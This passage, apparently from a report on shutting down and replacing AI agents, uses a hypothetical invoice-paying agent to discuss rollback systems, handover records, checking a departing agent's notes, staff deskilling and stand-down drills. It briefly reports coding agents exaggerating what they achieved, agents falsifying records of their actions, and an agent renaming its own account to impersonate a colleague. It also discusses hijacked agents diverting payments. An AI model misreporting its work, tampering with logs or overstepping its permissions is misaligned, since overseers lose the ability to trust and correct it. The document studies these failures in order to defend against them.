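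A 48-hour period can still be too short. If the payments agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on Friday, the period ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the finance department is back at work. Soft deletion also covers only the kinds of deletion it was built for. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a command had deleted tables inside a database. A reply explained that the safeguards in the PocketOS case didn't apply. The volume itself had not been deleted, so there was no volume to restore.

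Hidden records also make other software more complicated, because every search has to exclude them. Willison's *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* summarises a developer's proposal to move deleted records to a separate table instead. Staff can still recover them by hand, and the company can easily delete them permanently once it no longer needs them.

*Staged changes* collect in a list for someone to review before they take effect. Railway offers this for a customer's hosting setup, and users can discard individual changes. If a clerk at the payments company reviewed the agent's changes to supplier records once a day, a correct change could wait a full day. The PocketOS agent bypassed the review by sending its request directly to Railway's programming interface, so staging protects only if the agent can't make changes any other way.

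An *outbox* holds emails, payments and other external effects until the agent has finished a task and something has checked the result as a whole. Khan's gate instead checks each action separately. A message the agent writes soon after opening an invoice could wait in the outbox for more than an hour. But if the agent needs a supplier's answer to finish the invoice, its question can't wait there, because the agent would never finish.

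A *delay on large transfers* keeps a payment from reaching its commit point. The payments company might hold anything of $25,000 or more until the next working day. An invoice that isn't due yet can still be paid on time if the agent submits the payment a day early. The limit should apply to each supplier's daily total, since a hijacked agent could otherwise split $48,000 into two payments of $24,000. The delay helps only if somebody checks the waiting payments.

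The company can keep *separate backups* in a storage account that the agent has no credentials for and where even an administrator can't delete recent copies. The agent works at full speed, but after a restore, staff have to re-enter everything that has changed since the last copy. PocketOS had three months of bookings to re-enter.

None of these preparations helps much once a secret has been disclosed. If the agent emails a bank password to a stranger, the company can change the password to limit what the stranger can do, but it has no similar remedy if the agent emails a list of employees' salaries. The outbox is the only preparation in the table that offers real protection against this kind of disclosure, because it can stop the email before it is sent.

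### Recovery systems published in 2026

#### Planarian

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine saved copies of an agent's own files and programs with compensating actions in other systems. Otherwise, restoring an agent's report about a database update would leave the report out of step with the database. Planarian works as follows:

1. Between tool calls, it saves the agent's files and running programs and notes its position in a log of requests to outside services.
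2. When the agent changes a remote database, a program between the two saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected. It does all this in one transaction, so a crash can't leave it half done.
3. On a rollback, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order until it reaches the noted position, and then restores the files and programs.

In a test that replayed an agent's requests from 50 database tasks, all this made each database request take about 1.3 times as long. It added only about 3% to the total time, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

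Planarian's prototype can undo remote changes only in databases that use SQL, the standard database language. It blocks remote requests that it can't undo, which is safe but would stop the payments agent from doing much of its job. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works on. The payments company's clerks use the same accounting system as the agent, so a rollback could overwrite a clerk's correction, much as restoring a saved file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

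#### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to prevent effects that would need reversing. It makes the agent's local changes in a separate copy and holds external effects in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task and either applies everything or discards it.

The check covers the whole task because each step can look harmless by itself. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, writes a summary and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are normal, but if the summary includes the key, the message would leak it. Cordon records what the agent derived each result from, so it can trace the message back to the log.

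The researchers tested 45 tasks that involved such risks. Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 before any harm, while Cordon stopped all 45. Discarding a task's changes took about 4 milliseconds. Tasks also finished 25% to 28% faster than without Cordon, excluding time spent waiting for human approval, which could easily be the longest part of a real task. Once Cordon has released a payment or an email, it can only help compensate for it.

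#### Other approaches

Several other systems differ mainly in which component works out how to undo an action. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans a job, and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. This saves developers from writing them, but the company then depends on the model to have planned the right action, such as a refund. STRATUS gives the task to a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of everything that other agents have done. Before each action, POLAR looks for a way to undo it, and refuses actions that seem too hard to reverse. It checks each action against a description of the current state, without simulating everything the action would change.

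*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes another system, DART, which looks for a restore point consistent with effects that have already happened. Zhuang and colleagues point out that DART needs a job with clearly defined steps, which makes it less suitable for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. The payments agent follows roughly the same steps for each invoice, so DART might suit it better than it would suit a coding agent.

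*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews a range of such designs and finds that every guarantee about external effects depends on a specific mechanism with limited scope, such as a compensating action or a service that recognises repeated requests. A company therefore has to check each system its agent uses to see what it allows, because no general undo function is available to buy.

### How rare rollback is

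Few published designs for agents include rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of them, or about 6%. None measured whether an agent's external effects could be reversed after its permission to act had ended, as when a company has revoked a suspect agent's access. Many of the 435 works are about memory or benchmarks and had little reason to include rollback, so the 6% isn't an estimate of how common rollback is among agents used in business.

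*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 46 research papers about agents and 17 other public documents, including technical manuals and engineering notes. It checked whether each document described a way to undo, compensate for or otherwise repair an external effect, not counting retrying the task. Only two did so clearly, both of them research papers. Another 38 did so partially, often by mentioning rollback without explaining which effects it covered. By comparison, 40 documents clearly described how the agent used its tools.

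One person did most of the coding for this review, and the researchers chose unusually detailed documents. The companies behind them may also have unpublished recovery methods, as Railway's customers discovered. But an unpublished method doesn't help a customer choose an agent, because the customer usually has only the public documents to go on.

Even a good rollback would fix only some failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

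The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. Instead of finding Turner, it changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Someone could have changed the name back in a few seconds, but only if they knew the agent had changed it.

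## Handing the work to people or to another system

The company still has to pay the 400 invoices that arrive every day while staff deal with the payments agent and its mistakes. A *handover* transfers the agent's duties, and the knowledge they require, to a person, another agent or a simpler program.

### What the successor needs

A successor that gets only the agent's files can often work out what was going on, but slowly. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this delay for agents that fix software. They interrupted one agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had a second agent continue from the same files. In some runs the second agent had only the files, while in others it also had the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed fields.

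When both agents used the same model, the successor needed a median of 99 logged events (model actions and tool results) with the files alone, 41 with the log, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured note. The share of tasks it solved improved much less, from 46.4% to 52.5% at best. With the files alone, the successor had the most work to redo when the first agent had already tried something that failed. Similarly, if a supplier has ignored two questions about the price on an invoice, that invoice looks the same in the accounting system as one nobody has opened.

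The structured notes covered what had changed, what evidence the first agent had seen, what was still uncertain, what to verify and what might need undoing. A handover record for the payments agent could follow the same pattern:

| Part | Sample entry | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and deadlines | Pay invoices by their due dates. Send the day's payments at 11 a.m. Update the table of payment dates every morning. | Supplier contracts and bank records |
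| Open tasks | Packaging supplier, $18,200: instruction sent, no reply from the bank. Ask the bank before paying. | The bank |
| Failed attempts | Label printer: two questions about the price, no answer. Phone instead. | The mailbox |
| Exceptions and reasons | Don't pay one supplier's second quarterly invoice, because its billing software sends a duplicate. | The supplier |
| Restrictions | Do not pay a new supplier until the finance manager approves it. | The finance manager |
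| Contacts | The clerk who explained the two-currency supplier; the bank's fraud desk | The staff directory and the bank |
| Known dependents | The cash forecast, a buyer and a warehouse script all use the table of payment dates. There may be others. | The folder's access log |

The reasons let the successor tell when an exception no longer applies. If the supplier replaces its billing software, for example, the second invoice may be real.

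Restrictions need exact wording, because summaries tend to soften them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested several ways of passing a firm restriction from one agent to another. When the handoff put a plan or deadline ahead of the restriction, an auditing model found a loss of information in about 28% of 120 cases. It found none when the next agent received the restriction directly.

### Four possible successors

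The company could hand the work to trained clerks, a standby agent on another model, a rule-based program, or a small team that pays only urgent invoices.

| Successor | How soon it can start | Running cost | Faults it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Within hours if they have practised and have working bank accounts | High: more than eight clerks for the full volume | Few, but the same fraudulent email could fool them |
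| Standby agent on another model | Within minutes if the auditors have already approved it; otherwise perhaps six weeks | Moderate: testing after every change to the main agent | Memory, instructions and tools, and possibly weaknesses common to many models |
| Rule-based program | Within minutes | Low, though someone has to keep the rules current | Wrong supplier records, but emails can't persuade it |
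| Reduced service | Within an hour or so if a list of urgent duties exists | Low at first, but the backlog grows | Errors in the records that show what is urgent |

A standby agent can handle the full volume at once, but it may repeat the main agent's mistakes. If the main agent paid a fraudster because of a false note, a standby that reads the same memory file may pay the fraudster too. A standby on the same model may fall for the same trick, and both agents stop working if the supplier withdraws that model. Lu warns that even different AI supervisors can rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement doesn't prove that an action is safe. A standby should therefore run on another supplier's model and use a copy of the memory that someone has checked.

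A simple rule-based program can do much of the work. Suppose it pays an invoice only if the amount matches an order exactly, the supplier is an existing one, and the bank details haven't changed. If 70% of 400 daily invoices pass, the program pays 280 and leaves 120 for people. At ten minutes each, those take 20 hours, or a day's work for two or three clerks. Processing all 400 by hand would take more than eight.

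Reduced service mainly gives the company time to arrange a replacement. If 40 of the day's invoices are urgent, one clerk can pay them in under seven hours, but the other 360 wait. After three days the backlog is 1,080 invoices, or 180 hours of work. The company could reasonably start with reduced service and switch to the program and a few clerks the next morning.

Keeping any of these successors ready costs money. The consultancy Capgemini advises companies to budget for maintaining and testing an agent's backup plan, and to ask whether the people who would take over have the documentation, knowledge and tools they need.

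### Replacement before shutdown

Lu describes a coordinated shutdown for test environments that also suits a planned stop in a business:

1. While the agent works normally, protected software records every task it starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions each one uses.
2. Before the stop, the operator disables anything that would start when the agent goes silent.
3. A trusted replacement takes over any service that must continue.
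4. The operator stops the agent, cancels its remaining tasks and schedules, and revokes its access.
5. An independent verifier looks for programs still running, tasks still pending and access that still works.

The second step is easy to forget. Suppose an engineer, worried about outages, wrote a program that pays every approved invoice if the agent sends no signal for ten minutes. Stopping a hijacked agent would then trigger a payment run, which might include the criminal's invoices.

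During the third step both systems are working, so both could pay the same invoice. To avoid this, the company can transfer one queue at a time and remove the old agent's permission to pay invoices in that queue just before the new system takes it over. If both systems build their idempotency keys from the supplier and invoice numbers, the bank can also reject a duplicate payment.

#### When the agent is too dangerous to wait

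A suspect agent can do harm while its replacement gets ready. If a hijacked agent steals $50,000 an hour and clerks need two hours to take over, leaving it running until then risks $100,000. Stopping it immediately delays about 100 invoices by two hours, which few suppliers will notice, so the manager should stop it before the clerks are ready.

Lu similarly prioritizes speed. Activity that could affect people or systems outside the test must stop without waiting for supervisors to agree, and the verifier checks an urgent stop afterwards. Lu notes that incomplete task records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so an urgent stop may interrupt unrelated tasks.

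This reasoning fails when a gap in service is itself dangerous, as it might be for an agent that assigns ambulances. Such a service needs a replacement already running that can take over in seconds, because no good choice remains once the emergency starts. The list of tasks triggered by the agent's silence also has to exist beforehand. If it doesn't, the manager should still stop a hijacked payments agent, then watch the bank account for new activity.

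### Whether to trust the departing agent's notes

The agent has more information about its own work than any employee has. But the manager is removing it, perhaps for misconduct, and its account of that work may be mistaken or deliberately misleading.

Even agents that nobody has hijacked overstate what they have done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports exaggerated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the result somewhere other than the place the request was linked to. A payments agent could similarly report a supplier as paid while the payment was still queued.

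How often this happens is less clear. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes, not of all sessions. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), most episodes took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust but did no damage.

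#### Final notes and continuous records

An honest agent can also leave out what it hasn't yet understood. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player had to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space for all the rules of a game.

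All six models learned less through notes. After eight rounds, the chain of agents had typically reached the level that the single agent reached after about four. Liu then changed the arrangement to find out why:

- When each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, the two strongest models did at least about as well as a single agent that had played them all.
- When each agent received only a note, but its writer could consult the full record, those models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the games where it was largest.
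- Asking for evidence, a revision of the old note or a structured ledger made little difference.

Most of the loss therefore came from writing each note from the previous one. A third, weaker model recovered only 40% when the note's writer had the full record. The games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses this large would occur in real work.

The record in these games contained what the agent saw and did, but not its reasoning. This suggests that a successor to a suspect agent can learn much of the job from a log, without the agent's help. A log of 118,000 invoices is far too long to read in full, though, so the successor would have to search it by supplier or type of problem.

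An agent that is stopped abruptly has no time to write final notes, but a continuous record of its actions will still be available. That record seldom shows why the agent did something, so the reasons for exceptions should go into the handover record when a clerk first explains them. The record has to be outside the agent's control, because some of the agents that METR investigated had falsified records of their actions.

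If the shutdown is routine, the agent can write final notes from the full record while it finishes its open invoices. If the manager suspects the agent, investigators can still question an isolated copy, but they should treat the answers as leads and check the agent's notes before giving them to a new agent.

#### Checking the notes

The successor should start by checking systems the agent couldn't alter. The bank can confirm which of the 60 open invoices the company has paid, and the mail server can show which questions went out. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) cites an audit in which false claims of success were about ten times rarer in the one area where a simulator could independently verify the result.

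Next, someone compares the notes with the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* does this by sorting an agent's plan, report and recorded tool calls into the same six types of action to expose differences. For the payments agent, any action that appears in only the notes or only the log needs investigation. If the agent is hijacked, omissions from the notes matter more, because an attacker would want to hide a payment.

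*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) argues that a handover should reconcile two partial accounts of a task instead of summarising whichever is available. Software can help compare the accounts, but a person should review the result. The paper also notes that a language model can write an inaccurate summary even when it has the source material. Clinicians who review AI-drafted handover notes still find omissions and errors.

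Exceptions take the longest to check. If 30 of the 180 exceptions affect the amount or destination of a payment, a clerk can confirm those with the original sources in about five hours and check the rest as they come up.

### Whether people can take the work back

Clerks are a useful fallback only if they can still do the job. Pentagon staff went back to Excel for some of the work Claude had done, but studies of other professions give more evidence of how well people perform without AI.

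The best-known study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, looked at Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises it. Four centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths, and doctors used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

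The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience can't explain the result. But the two groups of patients differed, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used an AI tool. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

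The trial has weaknesses too, since it ignored smaller polyps and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a company would have the most trouble just after a shutdown. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

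Randomised experiments show that people's performance can drop quickly when an AI assistant is taken away. In the largest of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people took a short pretest and then solved fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning. This group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the difference may reflect effort rather than ability.

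Other workers kept what they had learned. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies. When the assistant was down, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than a control group, but junior lawyers showed no average gain.

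Practice may explain part of the difference. The support workers still handled every conversation, whereas the payments clerks stopped paying invoices five months ago. None of these studies followed people who had stopped doing a whole job for months, so they can't show how much the clerks have forgotten.

The company may also overestimate how well its clerks can work without the AI. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that predictions based on people's AI-assisted results overestimated how well they would later solve logic puzzles alone. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of language models, six of them students, to work without them for four days. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take, and some postponed work or accepted lower quality. If clerks who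 are out of practice take 15 minutes per invoice instead of ten, the company needs 12 or 13 clerks for a day's invoices rather than eight or nine.

A company could maintain the skill by having eight clerks pay 5% of invoices, or 20 a day in total, by hand. This would take each clerk about two hours a week. It would also keep their bank logins active and give them a reason to learn new exceptions.

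### What a retired agent leaves behind

Some of an agent's effects remain after the handover. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sorts them into six kinds and gives a test question for each.

| Kind of debris | Test question | Example at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organisation, even if the system never affected them? | Suppliers who heard about the fraud ask for payment in advance |
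| Accountability | Can the organisation name who must put things right? | Finance and the software vendor each expect the other to act |
| Capability | Could staff do the original task competently today? | Clerks don't know the exceptions |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | The fraudster is still on the list of trusted suppliers |
| Procedure | Does the workflow still assume the system's output? | The warehouse script holds back orders because of disputes that ended weeks ago |
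| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its decisions? | A small supplier is still waiting for money the agent wrongly withheld |

Only some of these problems count toward the cost of shutting down the agent. The lost skills and the broken warehouse script do, because they matter now that the agent is gone. The debt to the unpaid supplier does not, because it results from the agent's error, as a double payment would.

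Frimpong uses two cases with very different evidence. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's". The tool might have influenced how recruiters judged applicants afterwards, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows this.

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, and reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case shows that switching a system off doesn't repair its damage. But most of the harm came from decisions made while the system was running, so the case provides little evidence about the disruption a shutdown causes.

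Frimpong proposes a withdrawal checklist that includes preserving the system's outputs and decision logs, comparing procedures from before and after the system was introduced, and naming an officer responsible for the remaining risks. Organisations may avoid recording evidence that others could use against them, so Frimpong thinks the checklist would need backing from regulators or large customers, and some protection for honest reporting. Nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces debris in practice.

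The checklist also conflicts with the common instinct to remove every trace of retired software. In IT Brew, Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight describes cleaning up after an agent until it is almost as if the agent had never existed. Removing credentials and scheduled jobs makes sense because they could still do harm. But if the payments company also deletes the logs, it may never find the other suppliers that the agent failed to pay.

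## Testing whether a stop is affordable

The payments company now has a plan for each part of a stop, and the finance manager expects a stop to cost about $4,000. But nobody has tried the plan, and the estimate is probably low because it includes only the dependencies the plan's writers knew about.

The warehouse script that reads the agent's table of payment dates works while the agent is running, so nobody has a reason to mention it. Even if staff find the script, they may not know what it does when the table is a day old. It might keep using the old dates, release every order or block them all. The surest way to find out is to stop updating the table and watch what the script does.

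### Google's planned outages

Chubby is an internal Google service that helps programs on many computers agree on things such as which one is in charge. Its global installation has five copies in distant parts of the world, so it hardly ever fails. Engineers began to build services on the assumption that it never would, and when it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways that users noticed.

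*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes the remedy. Google sets an availability target for global Chubby. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If real failures haven't pushed availability below the target in a quarter, engineers take Chubby down on purpose. Any service that can't run without Chubby then fails soon after its developers add the dependency, while the dependency is still fairly easy to change.

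Google had also tried to control dependencies by reviewing each team's plans before letting the team use a shared installation of Chubby. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, published in 2006, explains that developers often couldn't predict how their own services would grow. One project used Chubby to keep track of occasional data uploads by a few people. Two other services then reused its code for many more people, and eventually needed more space than all of Chubby's other users combined. Moving their data elsewhere took about a year.

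The same paper shows how a dependent system can turn a brief interruption into a long one. When Chubby's lead server fails, another takes over, which took 14 seconds in one typical case. One team's system of several hundred machines responded to each such change with a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes.

Short natural failures don't expose many of the problems that a longer stop would cause. In a sample of 61 Chubby outages, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, and most applications weren't much affected by outages that short. If a payments agent restarts in a few seconds every night, the restarts show that it can recover, but they don't test whether the warehouse can manage without it for a morning.

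The company could copy Google's method by promising that the agent will be available for 99% of working hours. A quarter has about 504 working hours, so this allows roughly five hours of downtime. If faults have taken one hour, the company can use the other four for a planned stop. Publishing the target also warns the treasury analyst and the buyer that the agent will sometimes be off.

### Netflix's server terminations

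Netflix's program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with any problems. Developers know that any server may disappear, so they write software that keeps working when one does. Netflix later practised losing a whole region of Amazon's cloud. When a real Amazon fault hit a region in September 2015, Netflix credited these exercises for keeping its disruption brief.

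Google notes that causing failures like this differs in purpose from a planned outage. Netflix tests whether its service survives the loss of a part, while Google wants other teams to stop assuming that Chubby is always available. The payments company needs to know both whether suppliers still get paid and whether other departments can cope.

Netflix can terminate servers at random because it has many interchangeable ones. A company with only one payments agent could also safely terminate the agent's harness at random if the session log is stored elsewhere and the bank recognises repeated payments. But the replacement would start too quickly for other departments to notice, so testing how much they depend on the agent requires a longer stop, with someone ready to do its work.

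### Mandatory leave in banks

Since the 1990s, US bank supervisors have advised banks to make employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and moving money, take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties each year. A colleague does the work in the meantime. The employee shouldn't have remote access, which would let them keep doing the work.

One reason is that many frauds need constant attention. A clerk who steals one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's, then cover that gap with a third. If the clerk is away for two weeks, a colleague is likely to find an account that doesn't balance. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days off in 2007 and later told investigators that this should have alerted managers. The other reason is that the bank learns whether anyone else can do the job.

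Both reasons apply to an AI agent. Suppose a hijacked payments agent diverts money and then answers the suppliers who complain. If clerks take over the mailbox for two weeks, they will see the complaints. They are less likely to notice a theft that the agent doesn't have to keep hiding, such as a single payment to a fake supplier two months ago.

Replacing the agent completely for ten working days would take clerks about 670 hours. The company could instead have one clerk handle a tenth of the suppliers for two weeks, then move on to the next tenth. The clerk would process 40 invoices a day, which is nearly seven hours' work, and the rotation would cover every supplier in 20 weeks.

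### A stand-down drill

In a *stand-down drill*, a company stops active agents as if they were under suspicion, to find out what stopping them disrupts. Suppose the company wants to test the payments agent together with the currency-conversion agent that helps it. Both send work to a program that also pays wages, so that program has to keep running.

1. **Set limits.** The finance manager chooses four hours on a Tuesday morning and a cost ceiling of $4,000. Someone else gets the authority to call off the drill, for example if an urgent payment gets stuck.
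2. **Decide whom to tell.** The bank and the security team need to know, so that they don't treat the drill as an attack.
3. **Stop the agents.** Whoever would be on duty in a real emergency does this, using only the written instructions. The clock starts when that person gives the order.
4. **Check that access is gone.** An engineer sends a harmless request with each credential and confirms that every system refuses it. The shared program should refuse new work from the agents but still accept payroll's.
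5. **Watch for late actions.** Staff watch the bank, the mail server and the accounting system directly, because a leftover program may not write to the agents' logs. They check again the next morning in case a nightly job has run.
6. **Run the fallback.** The rule-based program and the clerks pay the day's real invoices, since test invoices would contain only the problems that somebody had thought of.
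7. **Restore the agents.** Staff compare the open invoices with the bank's records, issue new credentials and restart the agents from a checkpoint.
8. **Record surprises.** Each one gets an owner and a deadline, and the next drill checks whether the fix worked.

#### Whether to announce it

If everyone knows the date of the drill, the buyer will copy the table of payment dates the night before, and the drill won't show that the buyer depends on it. A secret drill is more realistic but more likely to do harm, because people will make promises to suppliers that the company can't keep.

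The company could announce its first drill to departments in full. For later drills, it could tell them only that one will happen during the next month. The agents shouldn't find out beforehand in either case. If the plan is in a mailbox or folder they can read, they might finish tasks early or behave more carefully than usual, and the drill would then be closer to draining than to an emergency stop.

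### Measuring the result

Suppose the company runs the drill from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., with these invented results:

| Measure | What it counts | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to last external effect | Time from the order to the last payment, email or record change the agents caused | 5 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Duties missed | Tasks due during the drill that nobody did on time | 20, none urgent | 13, none thought urgent |
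| Time to restore | Time until invoices are being paid again, and until service is back to normal | 30 minutes and 8 hours | 15 minutes and 5.5 hours |
| Actions unaccounted for | Changes in other systems that staff can't match to a logged action | 0 | 2 |
| Cost | Work lost, service missed and repair | $4,000 | $4,900 |

The last effect was a payment. The agent had queued it before the stop, and the shared program completed it 47 minutes after the stop. All nine credentials had stopped working by then. A fence on the shared program, like the one in Zhu and Wang's protocol, would have blocked the payment.

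The agents missed 200 new invoices. The rule-based program paid 140, and three clerks, who were out of practice and needed 15 minutes per invoice, handled 48 of the remaining 60. The other 12 waited until the afternoon. These 12 invoices and the morning update of the payment-date table made 13 missed duties. Without the update, which had looked trivial, the warehouse script treated every supplier as being in dispute and blocked all new orders. A count of missed duties can therefore be misleading.

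*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) measures an outage as users experience it, from the start of the malfunction until normal behaviour resumes. The second restoration time is measured the same way, so it ended at 2:30 p.m., when staff had cleared the last of the backlog, although the agents had restarted earlier.

The two unexplained actions were emails to suppliers. An engineer traced them to a scheduled job on an old server that nobody had listed. Although the emails were harmless, this is the most serious result in the table because an attacker could have used the same job to keep working after the agents had stopped.

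Staff spent 42.5 hours on the stop:

- 12 hours paying invoices by hand
- 10 hours checking the 60 invoices that were open at 9 a.m.
- 12.5 hours stopping and restoring the agents
- 8 hours on disruption in other departments

At $60 an hour, this comes to $2,550. The company also lost $900 in early-payment discounts and spent $1,450 on a courier for parts that the warehouse script had failed to order.

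Fixing the script would cut the cost of the next stop to about $3,450, below the ceiling. It would also lower the threshold for stopping the agent before a half-hour investigation from a 16% chance of misbehaviour to 12%. Both thresholds are below the 17% chance in the earlier monitoring example, but 12% leaves more room for error.

The drill measures only the disruption a false alarm would cause, because the agents were sound and could return the same day. It doesn't cover tracing a false note through an agent's memory or finding a permanent replacement, which the company would have to practise separately.

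A four-hour drill on a Tuesday also misses anything that happens at the end of the month, such as the quarterly duplicate invoice. The company should vary the day and not let the finance manager always choose a quiet one.

### How often drills pay

Planning and observing the drill takes another 18 hours, so the whole exercise costs about $6,000. Its main financial benefit is making real stops cheaper, provided somebody fixes the problems it reveals. This benefit fades as people build new dependencies.

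A simple calculation gives a rough interval between drills. Let *D* be the cost of a drill, *g* the amount by which the cost of stopping grows each month without one, *s* the average number of real stops a month, and *τ* the number of months between drills. A real stop comes halfway between two drills on average, when its cost has grown by *gτ*/2. The monthly cost of drills and of this growth is therefore

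*D*/*τ* + *sgτ*/2

which is smallest when

*τ* = √(2*D*/(*sg*))

This formula has the same form as the Young–Daly rule for checkpoints. If 14 months without drills raised the cost of a stop from $4,000 to $40,000, then *g*, the monthly increase, is about $2,600. The best interval between drills is then a little under four months if a real stop happens every three months, and between ten and eleven months if one happens every two years.

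These intervals are rough, because dependencies don't build up at a steady rate and a drill won't find all of them. The calculation also leaves out what may be the largest benefit. A manager who knows that a stop costs little may act sooner against a hijacked agent, and ending one theft an hour earlier saves $50,000, enough to pay for eight drills.

The company can skip a drill if it has recently had a real stop and recorded the same measures. Google similarly skips its planned Chubby outage if Chubby has already failed that quarter. The company can also run a smaller test of part of the procedure, such as revoking one credential for ten minutes. Treynor and colleagues list regular practice among the ways to shorten recovery.

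A drill can itself do damage. Clerks may pay an invoice that the agent has already paid, or a supplier may lose patience. For an agent that assigns ambulances, the company should test the standby first on past calls and then on a small share of live ones, with the main agent ready to take back control. If even a planned stop would be too dangerous, the company depends too much on the agent, because an emergency stop would be worse.

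### What the rules require

Most existing and proposed rules ask whether someone can stop an AI system. Few ask whether the organisation using it could afford to.

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement addresses some of the harm an abrupt stop can cause, since an agent that halts halfway through a payment arguably isn't in a safe state. The article doesn't require anyone to keep the service going afterwards or to measure the losses the halt causes.

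These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect six days before the deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The date is August 2, 2028 for those built into products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it on either date.

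#### Bank supervisors

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to maintain and test an exit plan for every important service they buy from a supplier. Under its 2021 outsourcing policy, the plan must cover both an orderly exit and a *stressed exit*, such as one forced by the supplier's collapse. In its 2019 guidelines, on which the British policy drew, the European Banking Authority also asks banks to work out the time, money and staff an exit would need.

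An exit plan for a supplier doesn't fully cover stopping an agent. A bank could be ready to replace the company that provides its model and still not know which departments use an agent's output. An agent that a bank builds and runs entirely in-house might fall outside the outsourcing policy.

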